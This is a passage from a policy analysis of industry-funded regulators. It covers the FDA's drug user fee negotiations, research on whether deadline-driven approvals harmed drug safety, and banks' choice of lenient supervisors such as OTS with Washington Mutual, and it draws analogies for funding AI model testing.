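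The floor is meant to protect the public's contribution, but it can also take money from the FDA's other work. In years when Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises, the agency may have to cut activities unrelated to drug review, including work that no company pays for, so that it can still spend enough public money on drug review to be allowed to collect the fees.

The 78% figure applies only to the review of brand-name drugs and biological products. The FDA also regulates food, medical devices and other products, and it charges separate fees for some of them, including devices and generic drugs. All the fee programs together supply about half of the agency's budget, according to *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*, a report from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists.

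Companies' fees go into a common pool, but the FDA can spend them only on purposes listed in the law. These include reviewing applications, meeting with companies, inspecting factories for a pending application and monitoring the safety of approved drugs. The fees can't pay for checking advertisements once a drug is on sale, or for most inspections and enforcement unrelated to an application. The FDA therefore depends on money from Congress to police companies that mislead doctors about approved drugs.

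### Why the expiry date gives companies bargaining power

The FDA's authority to collect the fees next expires on September 30, 2027. The law sets out the steps for renewing it:

1. The FDA announces the process, holds a public meeting and takes comments for 30 days.
2. FDA officials negotiate with the industry. They must consult patient and consumer groups at least once a month and publish minutes of the industry meetings within 30 days.
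3. The FDA publishes a draft commitment letter, which lists the performance goals it has negotiated, and invites the public to comment on it in writing and at a second meeting.
4. The FDA sends its final recommendations to Congress by January 15 of the year in which the fees expire.
5. Congress votes on a bill to renew the fees.

The negotiators also influence the wording of the bill. In 2022, the agency sent Congress a draft of the new law and the performance goals, according to a letter in the Congressional Record (2022). Congress could have changed either, but it had little time to reopen an agreement that had taken months to negotiate. The president signed the renewal on September 30, 2022, the day before the new five-year period began, according to the FDA. The renewal was part of a stopgap government funding law.

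If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA would soon struggle to pay its staff. In fiscal year 2025, it employed the equivalent of 5,151 full-time staff on drug review, and their pay and benefits cost $1,219 million. The fees covered about $972 million of that, or roughly 4,100 posts. The agency's reserve is supposed to cover 10 to 14 weeks of operations. After that, Congress would have to replace more than a billion dollars a year or the FDA would have to lay off most of its drug reviewers.

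The companies would also suffer, since their drugs would wait longer for review. The Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to renew the fees well before the deadline because a lapse could disrupt drug development. A threat by the industry to let the fees die would therefore be hard to believe. Companies could much more credibly threaten not to endorse a particular agreement, which could turn a fairly routine bill into a fight in Congress just as FDA employees began to worry about their jobs. POGO reports that it is unclear what would happen to the fees if the two sides failed to agree.

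Paying the FDA gives the industry more power over the general terms of review than over any single decision. If the FDA rejects a company's drug, that company can't cancel the fees on its own, and its competitors may be glad of the rejection. But all the companies want faster answers and more advice, and they negotiate for those together.

Drug companies also get much more time with the FDA's negotiators than anyone else does. The FDA's page on the current renewal, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 meetings with industry between November 4, 2025 and January 8, 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups over about the same period. In one February 2026 meeting, 16 industry representatives, including employees of Amgen, Bayer and Johnson & Johnson, met with 10 FDA officials, according to the agency's minutes (FDA, 2026).

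An agency can charge an industry fees without negotiating with it as the FDA does. When POGO examined the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2016, the commission had to recover about 90% of its annual appropriation through fees. It proposed the fee amounts through ordinary rulemaking, and power companies could comment like anyone else. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told POGO that the FDA's system is "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda."

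### What changed at the renewals

The first agreement dealt mainly with how fast the FDA reviewed applications. Later ones added many other services. In the 1997 renewal, for example, the FDA set a goal of answering companies' formal appeals against its decisions within 30 days, so a company that lost a scientific argument with a reviewer could expect a quick answer from someone more senior.

Money for safety monitoring came more slowly. At first, the FDA could not spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The 2002 renewal let it do so for a drug's first few years on the market, and the 2007 renewal removed that time limit. Congress can evidently fix a fee law when renewing it, but the FDA went ten years without fee money for this monitoring and another five with only a limited amount.

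Meetings have become one of the main things companies get. The FDA now handles more than 4,500 meeting requests a year, 58% more than under the agreement that ran from 2013 to 2017. According to Makary, a drug company's chief executive complained that a couple of 15-minute calls could save months of guesswork. Patients also benefit if early advice prevents a badly designed trial. But the agency has struggled to keep up, and Kish admitted that it was still missing its goals for meetings, though it usually met its goals for reviewing applications.

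By 2022 the commitment letter had grown to 42 goals with deadlines, most of which the FDA aimed to meet 90% of the time, and more than 250 other commitments, such as pilot programs, workshops and public reports. The companies agreed to fund 352 new posts to do the extra work. Much of this was useful, and the letter included projects to improve safety monitoring. But every new promise takes up staff time that might have gone to work the industry hadn't asked for.

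The most disputed changes concern evidence. POGO reports that FDA teams held 70 closed meetings with industry between September 2015 and January 2016. In the resulting letter, the agency promised three things the industry had requested. It would pursue the use of patients' own reports about their health and of "real-world evidence", which comes from sources such as medical records instead of controlled trials. It would also explore new trial designs, including some that need computer simulations to predict how they would perform.

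Carpenter warned that real-world evidence would amount to deregulation unless researchers followed the principles of good trials, such as comparing a drug with a placebo and choosing the study's design before seeing the results. Supporters also had a reasonable case, because some diseases are so rare that a conventional trial may be impossible, and medical records can reveal effects that appear only after years of use.

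Kish says the negotiations cover process, not policy, and BIO agrees that they can't change the legal standard for approving a drug. The letter's wording is consistent with this, but in practice process can still affect policy. If the FDA spends years developing ways to use a kind of evidence that companies find cheaper to produce, its reviewers will probably accept more of it, even under the same legal standard. A fee agreement for AI could likewise commit a regulator to developing faster tests without mentioning how safe a model has to be.

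The fees still don't deserve all the blame for the shift. In 2016 the industry was seeking similar changes through the 21st Century Cures Act, which had already passed the House. Drug companies could have won those changes from Congress even if taxes had funded the entire FDA.

### The renewal due in 2027

The current negotiations began amid political doubts about the fees. Makary wanted to lower them to help small companies and academic inventors, but a well-run program was his first priority. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had spoken out against the fees (Hayes, 2025, *Yale experts urge reforming*). Even so, the two sides finished their talks in May 2026, and in August the agency published the proposed commitment letter, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

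The letter gives companies several new ways to avoid delays. The summary in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), by a law firm, describes these changes:

- The FDA would give priority to questions about the design of a "pivotal" trial, the kind a company intends to use as its main proof that a drug works.
- A company could discuss its factories with the FDA three to six months before applying for approval.
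- After a factory inspection that found problems, the company could ask for a meeting about how to fix them. The FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, to allow time for this.
- An outside contractor would study why the FDA fails to approve some applications at the first attempt.

The deadline extension matters because without it, a reviewer with an unresolved problem near the deadline must either approve the drug anyway or send it back for another round of review, which delays the drug by months. Three extra months give both sides a better option, at least for problems with factories. AI companies negotiating over a 30-day test might accept a similar rule, since a short extension would set them back less than a failed test.

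Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the agreement as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before, with less hiring. It turns several pilot programs into routine practice and would move submissions of real-world evidence into the FDA's ordinary review process. BIO (2026), a lead negotiator for the industry, has endorsed it.

The administration also used the talks to push companies to run early trials in the United States. The FDA first proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that held their first human trials abroad, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The final proposal instead halves the application fee, saving a company about $2 million, if it starts an early-stage trial in the United States. Since the fees must raise a fixed total, other payers would presumably make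 up the difference.

The industry won that concession but didn't get everything it wanted. At the February meeting, its negotiators objected to any change in the fee structure, but the final proposal changes it. They also asked the FDA to review requests to begin human trials faster, which the agency refused to negotiate, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. Companies would also lose some fee exemptions. Only businesses based in the United States could get the small-business waiver, and a company whose rare-disease drug had been exempt from the application fee would pay half a fee when it first sought approval of the drug for a more common disease. These losses are evidence that the industry doesn't simply dictate the terms.

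Patient and consumer groups saw an outline of the agreement in April, when the negotiations were nearly complete. According to minutes from the FDA (2026), several participants complained that it had no measures of public health, so nobody could tell whether the fees were making drugs safer as well as speeding up their approval. They also objected to new twice-yearly meetings between the FDA and industry about Sentinel, the agency's electronic system for monitoring drug safety, because independent researchers couldn't attend. Others doubted that the FDA had enough staff to keep its promises.

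The complaint about measurement seems the most serious. The FDA publicly reports the percentage of deadlines it meets, but it has no corresponding target for how many harmful drugs it detects or how soon. Such a target would be hard to design, because finding more problems could mean either better monitoring or worse drugs.

Therese Ziaks and colleagues at Yale, whose proposals Hayes summarises, want the FDA to let public representatives join the industry talks and to publish its replies to comments on the draft letter. They also want companies to finish the studies they promise to do after approval. They found that the agency held only six meetings with public groups during the previous round, which lasted more than a year, even though the law called for monthly ones. It did better this time, holding seven between November 2025 and May 2026, the last of them to confirm that the industry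 talks were over (FDA, 2026).

More meetings may do little to offset the industry's influence if the groups that attend also take its money. POGO examined the 42 groups listed as participants in the 2015–16 consultations and found that more than 90% had received money from drug companies and more than 35% had drug company personnel on their boards. A patient group can take such money and still represent its members honestly, but it may hesitate to oppose an agreement its donors support. An AI law that gave public groups a place in fee negotiations would need to fund their time and expertise, or AI companies might pay instead.

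The Yale researchers don't want to abolish the fees, because they consider the companies' money necessary given the layoffs at the FDA and proposed further cuts to public funding. The comment period on the proposed letter closed in October 2026, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027.

### The 2025 layoffs and shutdown

Supporters often argue that fees protect a regulator from politicians. Mass layoffs at the FDA in 2025 severely tested that claim. The Trump administration began the layoffs on April 1. By July it had dismissed nearly 3,500 employees, according to *Worst of Both Worlds*, a post from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's center for health law.

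The administration designed the April layoffs to spare product reviewers, but the layoffs still hit many other staff on whom reviews depend, as Citeline's *PDUFA VII Communications* notes. The FDA's financial plan shows that full-time-equivalent staff in drug review rose by almost 3% in fiscal year 2025, although that measure counts people who left during the year for the time they worked. The agency then expected the fee-funded payroll to fall by 6% in 2026. It had planned to fill 82 of the new company-funded posts in 2025 but filled 24.

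The FDA had the money for those posts. Its unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million during the year, and it expected them to reach about $600 million by the end of 2026. Fees can protect an agency's income, but the FDA is part of the executive branch, so the president's administration decides whom it may hire and dismiss. An AI regulator with a guaranteed levy could still be short of testers unless the law also protected its power to hire.

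The fees were more useful during the government shutdown, which lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The FDA can't collect new fees in a shutdown, so companies couldn't submit applications that required a payment. But it can spend fees it has already collected, and it began the shutdown with enough in reserve for about eleven and a half weeks of operations. Reviewers could keep working on the applications they already had. FDA officials also opened the renewal talks with industry on November 4, during the shutdown. Parts of the agency that relied on yearly appropriations had no such reserve.

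The companies may eventually get the unspent money back through lower fees. The law caps the reserve at 14 weeks of operating costs, about $408 million in 2026, and requires the FDA to reduce its fees if it holds more. The FDA estimated that it would exceed the cap by more than $100 million at the end of that year, and it expected to cut the 2027 fees as a result.

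## Did user fees make drug approval less safe?

Drug companies got faster decisions in return for their fees, and critics say that the faster reviews exposed patients to more dangerous drugs. Researchers have disagreed about this for more than twenty years, mostly over drugs that the FDA approved in the 1990s and early 2000s. The dispute matters for AI because a developer waiting to release a model would also want faster decisions in return for its fees.

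The most favorable explanation of the faster reviews is that the fees paid for more reviewers, who read applications as carefully as before but got to them sooner. If so, review times should fall as staff numbers rise, no matter who pays the staff, and the newer drugs should be no more dangerous than the older ones.

The deadlines that came with user fees could have made drug approval less safe, even if the money itself didn't. In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to finish 90% of its reviews within 12 months (later 10) for standard drugs and within six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. A reviewer who still had doubts in the last month might settle them too quickly. If that happened, safety problems should be most common among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline.

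Critics also fear that depending on the industry's money made reviewers lenient. If it did, the leniency should appear throughout the review rather than only at certain times, perhaps most clearly for the companies that pay the most. It should also increase as the industry's share of the budget grows.

These effects could occur together and partly cancel out, and only data can show which is larger. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, describe a trade-off in which shorter reviews carry more risk. Deadlines push the agency toward shorter reviews, while extra staff lower the risk for a review of any given length.

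### More reviewers, shorter reviews

The evidence that adding staff sped up reviews is fairly good. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. According to HealthDay, the agency had been hiring for about five years before the fees began, which helped the researchers separate the effect of staff from that of the new law.

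In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the fee law. Most of the law's effect came in the first five years. The law added staff and deadlines at the same time, so the estimate measures their combined effect.

If Congress had paid for the same reviewers with tax money, reviews would probably have become faster too. That helps the case for public funding of AI testing, but it doesn't show whether the faster reviews were as safe.

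### Did the newer drugs do more harm?

The simplest check is to count the drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared the share of approved drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before the fees and during the first two fee periods, and found no statistically significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but withdrawals are rare. PharmaTimes reports only 32 over 35 years, or about one a year. With so few cases, the rate could have risen by a quarter or more without anyone being able to tell.

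A broader measure also counts new boxed warnings, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a drug's label. In 2014, Frank and colleagues applied it to drugs approved over the same 35 years. Drugs from before the fee law had a 21.2% chance of being withdrawn or getting a new boxed warning, according to FDAnews, and the figure for later drugs in the study was 26.7%. But the FDA also got better at detecting side effects over those decades, and doctors and regulators became more willing to warn about them, so the rate could have risen even if the drugs were equally safe. Sidney Wolfe, a doctor and longtime critic of the FDA, thought the fee era had made drugs less safe, but in a commentary carried by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, he blamed the changes in law and attitudes that came with the fees as well as the money itself.

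In *The risk we bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson instead looked for harm among drugs with shorter reviews. She studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and adjusted for how many people took each drug, how ill they were, how novel the drug was and several other differences. The data covered 310 drugs and 96,751 serious adverse reactions in the first two years after approval, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped to fund the work. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. Average review times fell by about 14 months over the period, which at that rate would mean roughly 17% more serious reactions.

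Olson's other result is more relevant to the question of who pays. Once the analysis accounted for review speed, whether a drug had come in under the fee system made little difference. If fees had made reviewers lenient in general, drugs from the fee era should have done worse even when their reviews took as long as those of earlier drugs.

Grabowski and Wang asked nearly the same question about drugs launched between 1992 and 2002, but found no link between review time and serious adverse events after adjusting for other differences. Novel drugs had more adverse events, and so did drugs launched in the United States before or soon after their launch abroad.

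The second of these findings makes their result less reassuring. Before the fees, most new drugs went on sale abroad first, so American reviewers could learn from foreign patients' experience. Faster reviews gave them less time to do so. An analysis that adjusts for how long a drug had already been sold abroad therefore leaves out one of the main ways faster reviews could cause harm. Olson made a similar adjustment and still found a link between faster reviews and harm, but both studies may understate the full effect.

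A reviewer with ten more months could still have missed rare side effects. Grabowski and Wang point out that the final trials before approval usually enroll several thousand people at most, and normally miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. Rereading the application won't reveal a side effect the trials missed. More time helps if the reviewer uses it to question the data, consult outside experts or write a better warning, or if patients elsewhere are already taking the drug.

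Both studies also count voluntary reports to the FDA from doctors and others. Many reactions go unreported, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. On this evidence, faster reviews probably carried some extra risk, but nobody has measured it well.

### What happened just before the deadlines

Deadlines allow a sharper test, because a drug approved in the last weeks of its review can be compared with others from the same period. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008.

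The deadlines that came with user fees clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such pattern before the fee law. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month at first, then in the tenth after the deadline moved to ten months. That shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

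The researchers then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and they also had more safety alerts. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 1.5 times to more than 30.

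FDA staff had already found mistakes in the data for an earlier version of this work, which Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but replied in a 151-page memo that the agency's own records were missing many others. After the corrections, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

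Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Moving a few of them would change the result a lot, which is why the two sides argued over individual warnings.

FDA economists also challenged the 2012 paper. Their agency has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make their criticism wrong. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported clear errors in the paper's data and said it left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the errors and adjusted for those differences, the link with deadlines was no longer robust or statistically significant.

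The most plausible alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers may approve an easy application in month seven but still be discussing one with a worrying side effect when the deadline arrives. The drug would then have caused the delay, and the deadline would have done no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching similar drugs, but matching cannot account for reviewers' private doubts.

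Later research makes the deadline effect more believable. A 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to The People's Pharmacy's *Do Quick Approvals Mean More Safety Concerns?*, about a third of them later had a serious safety problem. Drugs approved near the deadline had nearly twice as many safety events as others, while those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer. Some of these drugs were also in Carpenter's data, so the study isn't a fully independent check. The good record of the quickest reviews fits the idea that easy drugs are approved early.

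Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found in 2021 that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges had more serious adverse effects. The difficulty of a drug is a less convincing explanation for this pattern, because there is no obvious reason why more dangerous drugs should be ready for approval at those times. Regulators seem to finish pending work before a break, and drug companies did not negotiate those dates.

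In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the label's wording. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs had been. A label written in a hurry may leave out a warning that would have kept the wrong patients from taking an otherwise useful drug. A rushed AI tester might likewise approve a model that is safe for most uses without working out which restrictions it needs.

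### Were the faster approvals worth it?

Even if faster approval did some harm, patients also gained from earlier access to good drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure both the harm and the benefit. They estimated that the fee law gave drug companies an extra $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. In terms of health, they estimated that the faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

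They also estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life from drugs that companies later withdrew. They called this an extreme upper bound, because they attributed all of those withdrawals to the fee law and assumed that the drugs helped nobody. Even on those assumptions, the gains were at least two and a half times the losses.

But the upper bound depends on how many people the withdrawn drugs killed, which the researchers estimated from voluntary reports. Their estimate for Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, was 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues used patient records instead, and estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease, of which about 44% would have been fatal. The lower figure implies almost 39,000 deaths. If each victim lost only five years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss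 of more than 190,000 years, over three times the upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together.

An FDA official dismissed Graham's numbers as the product of a model with many assumptions. The FDA might also have approved Vioxx without the fees or the deadlines, so it would be unfair to blame the fee law for all of those deaths. Still, the balance of harms and benefits depends heavily on how one counts this single drug. One bad mistake about a very popular product could cancel most of the benefit of years of good decisions. If the worst AI failures are also rare and very large, a regulator's average record will be weak evidence of whether its deadlines are safe.

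### Did the biggest payers get better treatment?

If reviewers were trying to please the companies that paid them, the companies that paid the most should get the quickest decisions. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith looked at each company's size and payments, and found that overall staff numbers explained review times far better than the source of the money did. *Regulating the Regulators* (Peña Brown, 2020), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, found little or no association between companies' total fees and their average review times.

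This result is expected because the law fixes the price of an application, so a company can't pay extra for a more lenient reviewer. A company's total bill is large because it has many applications and products. Such a company probably also has experienced staff who write better applications, so the test would be hard to interpret even if big payers did get faster reviews.

Payments to individuals seem to be more dangerous than fees paid to the agency. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, describes a study of 15 years of votes by the FDA's outside advisers. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for the drug. Such an adviser has a personal interest in one company, whereas an FDA reviewer draws a government salary from a pool that all the companies pay into, and so has much less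 reason to favor any one of them.

These comparisons between companies can't rule out leniency toward the industry as a whole, since every company would benefit from it equally.

### Aducanumab and Elevidys

Two recent approvals have persuaded many critics that the FDA has become too close to drug companies. In both cases senior officials approved a drug over strong objections from experts.

In 2019 Biogen stopped the two main trials of aducanumab (Aduhelm), its treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed certain to fail. It later found signs of a benefit in one trial but not the other. In November 2020, no member of the FDA's advisory committee voted to accept the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. An FDA statistician had also argued against the drug, but the agency's clinical reviewers and the leaders of its neuroscience office were more positive.

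The FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 under its accelerated approval rules. These allow a company to show an effect on a "surrogate", a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients, instead of the benefit itself. The surrogate was a reduction of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, resigned from the FDA's advisory committee in protest. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024.

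Elevidys is a gene therapy from Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics center, approved it for four- and five-year-olds in June 2023. The agency's outside advisers had narrowly supported approval, but its staff reviewers had recommended against it. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers again and opened the treatment to many older patients. In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. The FDA asked Sarepta to suspend shipments, then let them resume for patients who could still walk, and later narrowed the approval to that group.

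Fees don't explain either decision well. Biogen owed its fee whether or not the FDA approved aducanumab. Sarepta owed no application fee for Elevidys, which qualified for the rare-disease exemption. The staff whose jobs depend on fees objected to approving Elevidys, but FDA leadership overruled them.

Deadlines don't explain much about these approvals either. The FDA approved aducanumab on the day its deadline expired, so it would count as a near-deadline approval in Carpenter's data. But the agency had already extended that deadline by three months, and seven months had passed since the advisers' vote. The first decision on Elevidys came more than three weeks late.

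A more likely cause is that patients with terrible diseases and few treatments demanded access, and some senior officials believed that uncertain evidence was good enough for these patients. Similar pressure helped create the fees during the AIDS epidemic, and a tax-funded FDA would face it too. The agency had also worked unusually closely with Biogen on aducanumab. Congressional investigators later counted more than 100 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between them in one year. Companies have used fee negotiations to get more meetings, so the fee system may have made that closeness seem normal, though it didn't require it.

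The prospect of industry jobs might also influence officials. Demasi reports that nine of the ten people who led the FDA between 2006 and 2019 later took roles linked to drug companies. More than a quarter of the staff who approved cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010 left to work or consult for the industry. These moves don't show why anyone approved a particular drug, and replacing user fees with taxpayer funding wouldn't stop officials from making them.

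### Drug regulators in other countries

Most rich countries charge drug companies for review, and several depend on the money more than the United States does. Demasi collected figures from six regulators, mostly for 2020 and 2021:

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry | Decisions on new medicines that were approvals | New drugs approved by a faster route in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |
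| United States | 65% | 69% (drugs center), 29% (biologics center) | 68% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |

The American figure of 65% covers the FDA's whole budget for human drugs, so it is lower than the 78% for the review of brand-name drugs alone.

The table only partly supports the critics. The two regulators that get the smallest share of their money from industry also approve the smallest share of applications. But the use of faster routes, shown in the last column, doesn't follow this pattern. Australia depends most on industry and seldom uses them, while the United States depends on it less than four of the others and uses them most.

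The approval rates are also hard to compare. The two FDA centers review new products under the same fee law, yet one approved 69% of the time and the other 29%. That gap is larger than the gap between any two countries in the table, excluding the biologics center. The rates also depend on how applications are counted. The FDA's own figure for first-attempt approvals in 2015 was far higher than either center's rate. A company may withdraw an application when it expects a refusal, so the approval rate depends on whether withdrawals are included.

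Regulators don't receive the same applications either. Companies often apply first in the largest markets, so a smaller country's regulator may mostly see drugs that have already passed a careful review elsewhere. It could approve nearly all of them and still have high standards. A regulator that rejects many drugs might be strict, or might just receive many bad applications.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of who pays, because the six regulators differ in almost everything. Following one regulator over time would be more informative. The industry's share of the European agency's budget rose from 20% in 1995 to 75% in 2010 and 89% by 2022. If the quality of evidence behind its approvals had fallen at the same pace, the case against fees would be stronger, although medicine and European law also changed a great deal in those years.

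### How much was the payer's fault?

The evidence that deadlines made drug approval less safe is stronger than the evidence that industry money itself did. The timing of approvals shifted when the deadline changed, and several studies link last-minute approvals to later safety problems. The December surges in approvals suggest that a deadline can have this effect even when no company has paid for it.

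Yet the companies that pay the fees share responsibility for the FDA's deadlines, since they made the deadlines a condition of paying and renegotiate them every five years. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the agency could have lost tens of millions of dollars for staff, as well as being embarrassed, if it missed the targets. Joel Lexchin, a drug policy researcher in Toronto, told Demasi that reviewers may have approved some drugs too hastily because they feared losing that revenue. A tax-funded agency might have been more willing to miss the same deadline.

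Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, would therefore rather fund drug regulators through general taxes or a levy on drug companies. Under a levy, the industry would still pay but could no longer bargain over how the regulator measures its success. Davis objects to the negotiations, and the same objection would apply to an AI regulator that promised thirty-day tests in exchange for fees.

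The drug companies' terms for paying fees are a more likely cause of the early limits on spending that money on safety monitoring than any deadline. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of fee-funded posts in drug review rose from 600 to 1,320, according to the National Academies. The office that monitored the safety of drugs already on sale, which included Vioxx for five of those years, grew from 52 people to 90.

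## What happens when banks and brokers fund their supervisors?

Critics of industry funding worry that a strict supervisor will lose the companies that fund it to a more lenient one. Banking is a much better place than drug approval to look for evidence of this. An American bank can choose which agency supervises it, and several of those agencies are funded by fees from the banks, whereas a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the FDA.

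### How a bank chooses its supervisor

A bank picks its supervisors when it picks its charter, the legal license under which it operates. These were the main choices until 2011:

| Charter | Who examined the bank | Where the examiners' money came from |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Assessments on national banks |
| Thrift, a savings bank that mostly makes home loans | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Assessments on thrifts |
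| State bank inside the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and the Federal Reserve | Assessments on banks (state); income from government debt (Federal Reserve) |
| Other state bank | State banking department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Assessments on banks (state); deposit insurance premiums (FDIC) |

Agencies funded by assessments have a lot of freedom to set them. The OCC's *Assessment of Fees* (2014), for example, raised charges for banks with more than $40 billion in assets by between 0.32% and about 14%, depending on their size. A law article, *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, objects that agencies funded this way don't answer to the legislature. Their supporters would call that an advantage, since Congress can't withhold their funding. But an agency funded this way needs its banks to stay under its supervision.

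Banks do change regulators by switching charters. Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004 (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013, *Inconsistent Regulators*). Small banks tend to prefer state charters, which come with lower fees and officials who are easier to reach. Large banks tend to prefer national charters to avoid dealing with a different regulator in every state. Letting banks choose has some benefits for the public, because it gives agencies a reason to drop pointless rules. But Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 that it would also make agencies compete to be lax.

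### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created OTS in 1989, after hundreds of thrifts had failed. It was a small agency with one kind of customer, so it would have lost much of its income and reason to exist if its biggest thrifts had converted to bank charters.

Countrywide Financial, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had been looking harder at how Countrywide valued houses. The Federal Reserve, its other supervisor, disliked "option ARMs", mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that their debt grew. Agarwal and colleagues, who cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis for this account, present the move as an example of a lender choosing its supervisor for the treatment it expects. Countrywide's losses led it to sell itself to Bank of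 America a year later.

The OCC was also funded by assessments, yet it scrutinised Countrywide, so industry funding evidently doesn't make every supervisor lenient. But it did mean that the OCC lost Countrywide's fees because it was strict, and that OTS gained them.

The largest thrift OTS supervised was Washington Mutual (WaMu), which had more than $300 billion in assets and 43,000 employees. The assessments WaMu paid made up as much as 15% of the agency's revenue, slightly more than each company's share of Regulator B's budget in the earlier example. John Reich, who ran OTS, called WaMu "my largest constituent" in an email.

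In 2005 WaMu decided to replace its low-risk, fixed-rate loans with high-risk mortgages that it could sell in bulk on Wall Street. It based staff pay more on the number of loans than on their quality, and fraud crept into its lending, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, drew on subpoenaed examination reports and emails and on interviews with more than two dozen people. It found that from 2004 to 2008, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly reported significant problems with Washington Mutual's lending, risk management and property appraisals, more than 500 serious deficiencies in all. The bank promised to correct them and didn't. OTS took no enforcement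 action to make it do so until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

OTS also resisted, and at times obstructed, the FDIC's attempts to examine WaMu for itself. The FDIC would have to pay depositors if WaMu failed, and WaMu held $188 billion in deposits. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it would have emptied the FDIC's insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't agreed to take over the bank. OTS would lose WaMu's fees if the bank failed, but also if strict supervision led WaMu to change charters.

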